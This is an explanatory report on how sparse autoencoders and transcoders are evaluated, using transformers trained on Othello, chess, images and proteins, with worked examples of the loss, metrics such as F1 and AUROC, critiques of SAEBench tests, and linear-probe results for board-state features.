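# Testing sparse autoencoders on transformers trained on games, images and biological sequences

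## Sparse autoencoders and transformers that do not read text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few fixed patterns drawn from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one concept that a person could name.

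Most work on sparse autoencoders concerns language models, where results are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the concepts a model ought to contain. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code, but acknowledged that they had no gold standard for judging the quality of a sparse autoencoder.

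In chess, some of the properties that a transformer might represent can be listed in advance. For example, a short program can check whether there is a knight on f3 in each of a million positions. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer that had learned from game records, then scored the features they learned against properties chosen by the researchers. The same idea extends, less neatly, to transformers for mazes, images and proteins.

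### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Each of its tokens is a move, and a whole game is a sequence of tokens, like a sentence in a language model. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start occupied).

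The model begins by looking up a vector for each token, which in Othello-GPT has 512 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, eight in this case. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and in a model of this kind only from earlier ones. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is an ordinary feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out the arithmetic in two lines, which in simplified notation are:

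x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both parts add their output to the existing vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a linear classifier turns this total into a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the true next token a small probability.

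An activation is one such internal vector, taken at one position and one depth. Activations are the raw material for a sparse autoencoder.

### Why one neuron often responds to unrelated things

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time often fails, where a neuron is a single unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

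The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because nearly perpendicular directions overlap slightly, one active property looks like the faint presence of several others. This interference is low if most properties are absent most of the time.

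Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this in tiny networks trained to store five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

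Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is less certain how much of this applies to large networks. A neuron can also come to respond to several properties without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. The loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one property and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two.

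Reading single coordinates makes even less sense in the residual stream, because one could rotate all its axes, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model with different coordinates. Researchers therefore have to search for any meaningful directions.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Suppose, then, that each activation really is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the set from examples of the sums. It has one hidden layer, much wider than the activation. Karvonen and colleagues used 4,096 or 8,192 hidden units for activations of 512 numbers. In the original version the encoder computes a strength for every hidden unit, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

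f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f is the vector of strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each hidden unit is called a latent. Its direction is one column of W_dec, and the latents and their directions together make up the dictionary. Many papers call the hidden units "features", but this report uses "latent" to avoid confusing the unit with the property it is supposed to represent.

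Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all M latents (the L1 norm). λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The autoencoder receives only activations, with no labels for knights or anything else.

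An invented example with small numbers shows the trade. Take the activation x = (2.1, 0.6, 1.0, 0.4), a dictionary of eight latents, and b_dec = 0. Three of the latents have these directions:

- A: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- B: (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0)
- C: (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)

Let each latent's encoder weights equal its direction. For A the encoder computes 2.1, adds an offset of −0.1 and gets a strength of 2.0. With offsets of −0.16 and −0.42, B and C come out at 1.0 and 0.5. A fourth latent, with direction (0, −1, 0, 0) and no offset, gets −0.6, which ReLU turns into zero, and let the other four be zero as well. The decoder then adds up

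2.0 × A + 1.0 × B + 0.5 × C = (2.0, 0.6, 1.1, 0.4)

The copy is off by 0.1 in two places, so the reconstruction loss is 0.02. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × 3.5 = 0.035, and the total is 0.055. Switching C off would lower the penalty by 0.005 but raise the reconstruction loss to 0.21, so C stays on. With λ = 1, it would lower the penalty by 0.5, so C would be switched off. If A were active exactly when there is a knight on f3, a researcher could use A to tell from the activation whether a knight is there.

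An autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty in the loss without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1, as in the example.

### Variants, and the transcoder

The L1 penalty has a side effect that no such constraint cures. It charges for the strength of a latent as well as for its use, and so it drags all strengths towards zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this shrinkage with a single latent that could copy an activation of size 1 perfectly. With λ = 1 the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1/2. The autoencoder reports half of what is there. Much of the later design work tries to separate the decision whether a latent is on from the estimate of how strongly.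 The main variants are:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty: the equations above, in the form that Bricken and colleagues used.
- Gated: one encoder path decides which latents are on, another estimates their strengths, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first.
- TopK: the encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty at all. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it to train 16 million latents on GPT-4.
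- JumpReLU: each latent has its own learned threshold, below which it is zero and above which its value passes unchanged. The penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths. This is the proposal of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*.

On the language model Gemma 2 9B, the JumpReLU team found that their autoencoders reconstructed activations better than Gated autoencoders at equal sparsity, and as well as TopK autoencoders or slightly better. Despite these differences in reconstruction, people and a language model judged randomly chosen latents from the three variants to be about equally interpretable. All the variants can also waste capacity on dead latents, which never activate. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures and cut this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, while Templeton and colleagues had about 65%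 in their largest.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the first term of its loss becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². Because it approximates a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one point, it makes it easier to trace how earlier latents produce later ones across all inputs. Transcoder latents seem to be about as interpretable as SAE latents. When Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 of each without knowing which was which, they judged 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE interpretable. Transcoders have already been used beyond text, for instance in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025). An extension, the cross-layer transcoder, lets one latent contribute to the outputs of several layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports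 far more dead latents in these transcoders with JumpReLU than with TopK.

### What the transformers take in

Non-text transformers fall into groups by the form of their input, which determines how informative a match between a latent and a property is.

Many transformers that do not read text take sequences of symbols, such as game records, mazes written as lists of connected cells, or proteins, where each token is an amino acid. The symbols usually don't include the properties researchers want to find. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) stress that the Othello model receives move sequences and no information about the rules. A disc changes colour whenever the opponent traps it between two of their own, so the colour of the disc on a given square can depend on many earlier moves. If a latent tracks that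 colour, the model must have computed it from the moves.

Other transformers receive the state directly. A chess engine can take 64 tokens as input, one per square, each encoding the piece on it. A latent for "knight on f3" is then close to a copy of the input, so finding one shows little. The informative properties are those the network has to compute, such as whether a piece is pinned or which reply is good several moves ahead.

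Images and recordings are continuous. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small square patches and converts each patch's pixel values into a vector. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) covers ReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders on such models, and *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes a TopK autoencoder for POYO+, a transformer trained on neural recordings. No set of rules determines whether a patch shows a dog's ear, so people have to label it, and their labels can be wrong or missing.

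A transformer trained on non-text data can have the same design as a language model. Othello-GPT has the architecture of the GPT language models and the same training objective, predicting the next token. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The chess model that Karvonen and colleagues studied takes games written as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The resemblance is weaker for models that are not trained to predict game records. Protein models often learn by filling in hidden amino acids, and a chess engine learns to choose strong moves.

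### The measures

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labeled examples to read a property from a model's activations. If it succeeds on unseen data, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect the property. A sparse autoencoder learns its latents without labels, so comparing them with probes can show whether it recovers properties that are linearly readable from the activations.

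To score a latent against a property, researchers treat the latent as a detector that is on or off. Suppose 100 of 1,000 positions have a knight on f3, and the latent is on for 80 positions, 60 of them correctly. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, here 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of true cases that it detects, here 60/100 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a latent that was never on would be right for 900 of the 1,000 positions.

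Precision, recall and F1 all depend on the activation threshold at which the latent counts as on. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the latent activates more strongly on a random case with the property than on a random case without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

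Two other measures need no list of properties. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input; the worked example above has three. Loss recovered measures how well the larger model still predicts when the reconstruction takes the place of the original activation:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%.

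This measure is more lenient than it sounds, because wiping out the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 16-million-latent autoencoder of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on this scale. But by the measure they prefer, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

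Even an accurate measure of how well a sparse autoencoder copies activations would not show whether its latents explain them. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then copy perfectly with one latent active at a time while explaining nothing.

For games, images and proteins, the question is therefore whether the latents match properties that somebody named in advance. Karvonen and colleagues tested this in chess with 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. They measured coverage, which is how well the best single latent detects each property, and board reconstruction, which is how well the high-precision latents together rebuild the position. A match is informative because the autoencoder never received the list of properties. When no latent matches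 a property, the result is harder to interpret, since the autoencoder may have failed to pick out the property or the model may never have represented it.

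## How the test differs from the one for language models

Researchers can't write the kind of list for a language model that they can for chess, so they judge its dictionaries with indirect tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight of these tests and applies them to more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs, trained on the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

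The tests support different claims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four of them. A dictionary may recover a specified set of features (recoverability). A description of a latent may correctly predict when the latent activates (interpretability). An explanation may identify computations that the model performs (faithfulness), and a latent may help with a practical task (utility). Success on one of these doesn't imply success on the others, and recoverability is hard to test without a list of the features to be recovered.

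### Reconstruction at a given sparsity

The oldest test plots loss recovered against L0. If two autoencoders have the same L0, the one that recovers more loss is better. The test measures how much of the information the model needs a few active latents keep, but not what those latents represent.

SAEBench tested Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones to learn broad and narrow concepts together. They recovered less loss than TopK autoencoders at the same sparsity, but at L0 values between about 40 and 200 they came first on five of the eight tests. Those five tests all involve detecting or separating concepts.

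Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a wider gap on artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. All four captured about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones, and TopK found 43%. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers generated the data. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can capture most of the variance while missing over 90% of the directions, but we can't use it to estimate how much a dictionary for a real language model misses.

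### Explanations scored by prediction

A second approach tests whether a short description of a latent can predict when it activates. One language model reads passages on which the latent is active and writes the description. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict whether the latent will activate on other passages.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the SAEBench procedure. Each passage is 21 tokens long. The explainer receives 15 passages, ten from the latent's strongest activations and five from a sample of weaker ones, with the active tokens in brackets. The judge receives 14 other passages, two with strong activations, two with weaker ones and ten chosen at random. The score is the judge's accuracy.

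If the latent is inactive on all ten random passages, a judge who always answered "inactive" would have an accuracy of 71% (10 out of 14). In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average score of 0.839 for a widely used autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, which is above that baseline but less impressive than it looks without one.

Other versions change the judge's task. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) distinguishes simulation, where the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates at a token, from detection, where it predicts only whether the latent activates anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the judge predicts whether the latent activates at one highlighted token.

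*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the scores depend on the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. The random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. With both simulation and detection, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict.

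Average scores were much steadier. Chanin likewise found that the score of 0.839 changed by only about 0.004 when he repeated the test with new random seeds. A researcher can therefore put some trust in the average over many latents, but much less in a claim that a particular latent is among the clearest. Even the average can be misleading, since Korznikov and colleagues obtained 0.87 from dictionaries with partly random weights, close to the 0.90 from fully trained ones.

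The test also leaves out of the score any concept that has no latent. Better sampling wouldn't fix this, because the test starts from the existing latents.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts from a concept and a set of texts labeled for it, such as positive and negative reviews. It compares each latent's average activation on the two groups, keeps the k latents with the largest difference, and trains a linear probe on those alone. With k = 1, it tests whether a single latent can detect the concept, which is close to what coverage measures in chess.

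Chanin judged one version of this test, called sae-probes, the most reliable of the six evaluations he audited. It uses 113 labelled datasets, compared with five in the original SAEBench version, and its scores varied by about 0.2% between random seeds. He used *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, to check whether sparse probing scores track the true quality of a dictionary. The scores tended to rise with quality. But with 16 latents per probe, nearly every trained autoencoder exceeded 99% accuracy at detecting single features, even though the average similarity between latents and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

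Telling good dictionaries from slightly better ones is even harder. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and the differences between variants were clearly larger than the noise on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction.

A high probing score shows that the dictionary has isolated a concept someone chose to label. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in SAEBench that such concepts are a small subset of what a language model encodes. Their larger dictionaries had about 65,000 latents, and even a test with 113 concepts covers few of them. A high score also doesn't mean that the dictionary is the best way to detect the concept. Chanin cites 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on latents did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

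### Removing a concept

If a few latents hold a concept completely, switching them off should remove the concept and change nothing else. SAEBench tests this in two ways.

In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from examples in which, say, all the doctors are men, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They then switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much more accurately the classifier recognises professions. In targeted probe perturbation, they train one probe for each of several classes, switch off the latents for one class, and check that only that class's probe loses accuracy.

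In principle this test is stricter than sparse probing, because any trace of gender left in other latents would still bias the classifier. In practice both scores have serious flaws. Chanin found that when he switched off 500 latents, the scores fell during training, as if an autoencoder got worse as it trained. On the artificial data, spurious correlation removal with ten latents ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. He advises researchers to use neither score. This weakens the case for the Matryoshka design, since two of its five wins in SAEBench came from these tests.

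Both tests also run only a classifier on the altered activations, not the language model. Another test in the suite, RAVEL, runs the language model after transferring latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". It checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. RAVEL's overall score was repeatable in Chanin's audit, but he could not check it against known features because artificial activations contain no cities or languages.

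Successfully changing a model's behaviour with a dictionary is evidence that the dictionary is useful, but other methods can change behaviour too. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between languages directly to the activations scored 84.5, while a similar method using the dictionary's latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary didn't necessarily cause the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that an edit can succeed through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, and such an edit reveals little about how the model normally works.

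### A supervised dictionary for one narrow task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, came closest to testing a language model against a known set of attributes, like the positions of pieces on a chessboard. They chose a task that earlier researchers had analysed in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe every such sentence: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first.

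Because they knew the attributes of every sentence, they could build a dictionary by averaging:

direction for "Mary is the recipient" = average activation when Mary is the recipient − average activation over all sentences

The activation for any sentence is approximately the overall average plus three such directions, one per attribute. Changing the recipient from John to Mary means subtracting John's direction and adding Mary's. The edit counts as a success if the model then predicts the same next word as it does when given the activation from a sentence whose recipient is Mary.

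Researchers can attempt the same edit with a sparse autoencoder by removing one latent and adding another. Among autoencoders trained on sentences from the task, those with ReLU and an L1 penalty did clearly worse than the supervised dictionary, while Gated and especially TopK autoencoders came close to it when the researchers could pick the best latents for each edit. ReLU autoencoders trained on general web text did worst.

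A dictionary with about 100,000 latents could give every combination of the three attributes its own latent. Swapping one latent for another would then produce any edit perfectly, even though the dictionary had not separated the attributes. To guard against this, the researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced.

The method shows whether a dictionary separates and controls the attributes of one task, and it provides a realistic standard for comparison. However, it takes a lot of work, because someone first has to find out which attributes the model relies on, and the sentences have to follow a template. A result for names in one type of sentence is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

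### "Knight on f3" and "deception"

In the rest of this report, a known feature is a property of the input that researchers specify before they examine the dictionary, and the reference list is the set of these features. "There is a knight on f3" is easy to specify, while "deception" is very difficult.

| Question | "Knight on f3", chess model | "Deception", language model |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers list the features? | Yes for piece positions, partly for strategy | No agreed list |
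| Can a program label examples? | Yes, by replaying the moves | No, someone has to judge |
| Can they count misses? | Yes, as easily as false matches | Only on examples they have collected |
| Can they control the training data? | Yes, they can choose or generate games | Rarely |
| Who can read the examples? | Someone who knows chess | Most people, and language models |
| Could surface tokens explain the latent? | Partly, and a program can check | Often, and checking is laborious |
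| How large is the model? | Small | Usually much larger |

In chess, the features that describe where the pieces stand are easy to list, since 768 piece-and-square properties cover every possible placement. For strategic features such as pins and threats, Karvonen and colleagues relied on their own knowledge of the game and on earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero, so someone else might have listed different ones.

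Before listing examples of deception, researchers have to decide what counts as deception. A bluff at poker, a liar in a novel and a technically true but misleading advertisement might or might not count. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, and changing such latents affected what the model wrote. They also warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A latent that activates on a novel about a swindler could reflect only knowledge about lies.

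Without labels, a latent's misses are harder to find than its false matches. Templeton and colleagues noted that it is hard to measure whether an abstract concept is present in a text, so they had another language model rate passages on which a latent was active, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Such ratings can reveal false matches but not misses, which occur in passages where the latent was inactive. If one passage in 10,000 is deceptive, a researcher would have to read about a million random passages to collect 100 deceptive ones. Writing 100 deceptive passages is quicker, but it tests only the kinds of deception that the writer thought of. In chess, a program can check every position for a knight on f3, so it finds misses as well as false matches.

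Misses matter because sparse autoencoders produce them systematically. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. SAEBench tests for this with first letters. A latent for "starts with S" might activate on 95% of the words that start with S and miss the other 5% for no apparent reason. Someone who read only the passages where it activated would think it was perfect. A program can label first letters and some other features of text, but these are seldom the features that researchers care about most.

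Control over the training data helps researchers decide which features belong on the list. Li and colleagues trained their Othello model on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing random legal moves. Since those games contain no strategy, Karvonen and colleagues left strategic features off their Othello list. Their chess model was trained on 16 million human games, so it was reasonable to look for strategic features there. Nobody can say with similar confidence which forms of deception appear in the web text used to train a language model, or how often.

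In both settings, a latent can seem to track a concept when it only responds to surface tokens. Many of the latents that Karvonen and colleagues found in the board-game models merely reflected the presence of certain tokens. A latent that responded to the characters "Nf3" in the game record would often be active when a knight stood on f3. But the knight may since have moved away or been captured, and a program can find exactly those positions and check whether the latent switches off. The equivalent test for deception needs one set of passages in which people deceive without any word like "lie", and another in which such words occur innocently. Lamsiyah and colleagues count such hard counterexamples as stronger evidence than a label based on selected active passages, but researchers need judgement and time to build these sets for every concept.

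The chess model's small size makes experiments easier but the results less relevant to large language models. It has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, so Karvonen and colleagues could train over 500 autoencoders on it. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers, and commercial models are larger still. Results can change with scale even among language models. In SAEBench, the Matryoshka design had an advantage in spurious correlation removal on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents professions and similar concepts only weakly. Whether results from chess carry over to language models is therefore an open question.

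A latent's top examples are easier to interpret in text than in chess or protein sequences. Most people can look at twenty passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and see what they have in common, and a language model can do the same for thousands of latents. It is harder to see that twenty chess positions share a pin, and a latent from a strong chess engine may track something that only a very good player would notice. The top examples for a protein latent are amino acid sequences, which mean nothing to a lay reader and may puzzle a biologist who works on other proteins. This matters most for latents that match nothing on the reference list, because someone can usually propose a description of a text latent, while a protein latent may stay unexplained.

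Whether exact labels are available depends only partly on whether the data is text. The English template sentences of Makelov and colleagues have exact labels, while photographs need human labels, as ordinary text does.

### Exact labels describe the input

A program that replays a game can determine exactly what is on the board, but not which variables the model uses to keep track of it. Makelov and colleagues raise the concern that in both board-game and text tests, a concept can be meaningful to people without matching anything in the model's computation.

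A latent that tracks its own variable perfectly can still get a mediocre score, even when all the labels are correct, if the reference list contains a slightly different variable. For example, Karvonen and colleagues illustrate a latent that detects a knight on f3 belonging to the player whose turn it is. Suppose that the reference list contains "white knight on f3" instead, that black knights never reach f3, and that White is to move in half of the test positions. Even a perfect latent would then be active on only half of the positions with a white knight on f3, so its precision would be 1, its recall 0.5 and its F1 0.67.

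Changing the entry to "knight on f3 belonging to the player to move" would raise the score to 1. But a researcher who changes the list after looking at the latents is fitting the list to the dictionary, so they have to test the new entry on games that weren't used to choose it.

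## Choosing a model and confirming that it holds the features

Before training a dictionary, researchers need a reference list with trustworthy labels and a model that represents the features on it.

### Where the labels come from

Labels for a reference list usually come from one of four sources.

| Source of labels | Example | What it guarantees | Errors it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game or maze | "There is a knight on f3" | A correct label for every input, if the program is right | Bugs and badly chosen definitions |
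| A scene generator, which draws images from chosen settings | "The cube is red" | The label matches the setting | The cube may be hidden from view |
| An expert database | "This part of the protein binds zinc" | Someone recorded evidence for the entry | Many true entries are missing |
| Human image labels | "The photo shows a dog" | Someone looked at the picture | Mistakes, disagreements and unlabelled objects |

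Labels computed from rules are the most reliable, but they still depend on definitions. Karvonen and colleagues count a chess piece as pinned if moving it would expose the king behind it. Players also call a piece pinned when it shields a queen, and a latent that detected both kinds of pin would have lower precision when scored against these labels.

Programs can also get the rules slightly wrong. In Othello, a player with no legal move misses a turn, but the game records don't mark this. A program that assumed the players always alternate would lose track of whose turn it is. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) avoids the problem by replaying each game through an Othello program.

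A scene generator's settings give exact labels for what is in a scene, but not for what is visible in the image. If a large sphere hides the red cube, a perfect latent for red cubes will stay inactive, and this will count as a miss because the scene is still labeled as containing one.

Gaps in a database mostly lower precision. Suppose a latent is active on 100 real zinc-binding sites, but the database lists only 70 of them. The latent's measured precision is 0.70, and the 30 apparent mistakes are unrecorded sites.

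Even rare mistakes in human labels matter when the property is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show a dog and that 2% of the labels are wrong in each direction. The labels then mark 98 of the photographs with a dog and 18 of those without. A latent that detected dogs perfectly would have an F1 of only 0.91 against these labels.

### Finding the board in Othello-GPT

A model may not represent a property even when the labels for that property are exact. Researchers check whether it does by training a probe for each feature on the list. Linear probes are the most relevant because a latent in a ReLU autoencoder is itself a linear classifier, which turns on when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold. If no linear classifier can detect a property, no single latent of this kind can either.

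The first results from Othello were discouraging in this respect. Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% for a copy of the model with random weights. A small neural network with one hidden layer, used as the probe instead, was wrong on 1.7% of squares for the trained model and more than 25% for the random one. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

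Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg revised this conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing each disc's label from black or white to "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then reached up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the black and white labels.

A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then:

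colour = m × t

The result is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. If the model stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can add them but can't multiply them, so it can tell which squares are empty but has to guess the colours of the discs. On average, slightly more than half the squares are occupied during a game, so guessing half the colours wrong would give an accuracy of about 73%, close to the 75% that the linear probes achieved.

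A non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself, which would explain why Li and colleagues needed one. Relying on non-linear probes is therefore risky, because they may compute a property that the model never computed. Nanda and colleagues describe the choice between the two sets of labels as an example of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Good latents could have scored poorly against a reference list of black and white discs, as in the earlier example of the knight on f3.

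Linear probes also detected which discs the latest move had flipped, a property that a researcher might not think to list. Their F1 was as high as 0.97.

Cao and colleagues remeasured the accuracy of "mine", "yours" and "empty" probes on 1,000 held-out games. Accuracy per square was 0.9940 after layer 5, 0.9948 after layer 6 and 0.9943 after layer 7, counting layers from 0. On a board of 64 squares, 0.9940 means about one wrong square in every two or three boards. If the errors were independent, about 68% of boards would be entirely correct.

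### Shared structure among the directions

The linear probes use 192 separate directions, three for each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions share parts. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each of the three states. It also learns a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix B. The score for a square s in state c is:

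score = r_sᵀ B f_c

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters. The linear probes reached the same accuracy using 98,304, but much of this difference could be removed without changing the type of probe. Only the differences between the three scores on a square matter, so two directions per square would be enough, and these would take 65,536 parameters.

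The rest of the saving is better evidence of shared structure. When the researchers plotted the vectors for the squares, the rows and columns of the board appeared in order. They could also reconstruct the separately trained linear probes from the new probe's parameters, almost perfectly when each square had 64 numbers. Cao and colleagues trained both kinds of probe again and found the structured one slightly less accurate (0.9920 against 0.9937).

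The structured probe reads the board from a matrix of 52 × 2 = 104 numbers, while the board needs 128 directions at two per square. If 104 dimensions are enough, the 128 directions can't all be perpendicular. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary would then have to separate overlapping directions, which could be harder than separating perpendicular ones.

### Chess, where some listed features may be absent

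In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained the eight-layer chess model later used in the dictionary tests, along with a 16-layer version. He adopted the "mine" and "yours" labels and trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece. The probes were 99.1% accurate on the eight-layer model and 99.6% accurate on the 16-layer one.

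The probes were still about 75% accurate on models with random weights, partly because so many squares are empty. The difference is clearer in the F1 scores for individual pieces, which were at least 0.97 on the trained models and between about 0.47 and 0.68 on the random ones.

Strategic properties gave much more mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes for them on the eight-layer model and on a copy with random weights. Some of the F1 scores were:

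| Property | Trained model | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the pieces | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| The player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| The player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The probes scored below 0.95 on six of the 15 kinds of property the researchers tested, including forks and pins. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent these six linearly, and say more experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all. A program could work out every pin from the positions of the pieces, but the model may never do so. The lack of a good latent for pins is therefore weak evidence against a dictionary. Researchers can score such features separately from those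 that probes detect well.

High scores need the same care. The probe for a queen scores only slightly better on the trained model than on a random network, since a queen tends to leave the board late in the game and even a random network preserves information about the move number. The probe for check scores perfectly on the trained model and 0 on the random network, but the game records mark a checking move with a plus sign, so the model could get the answer from a character it has just read.

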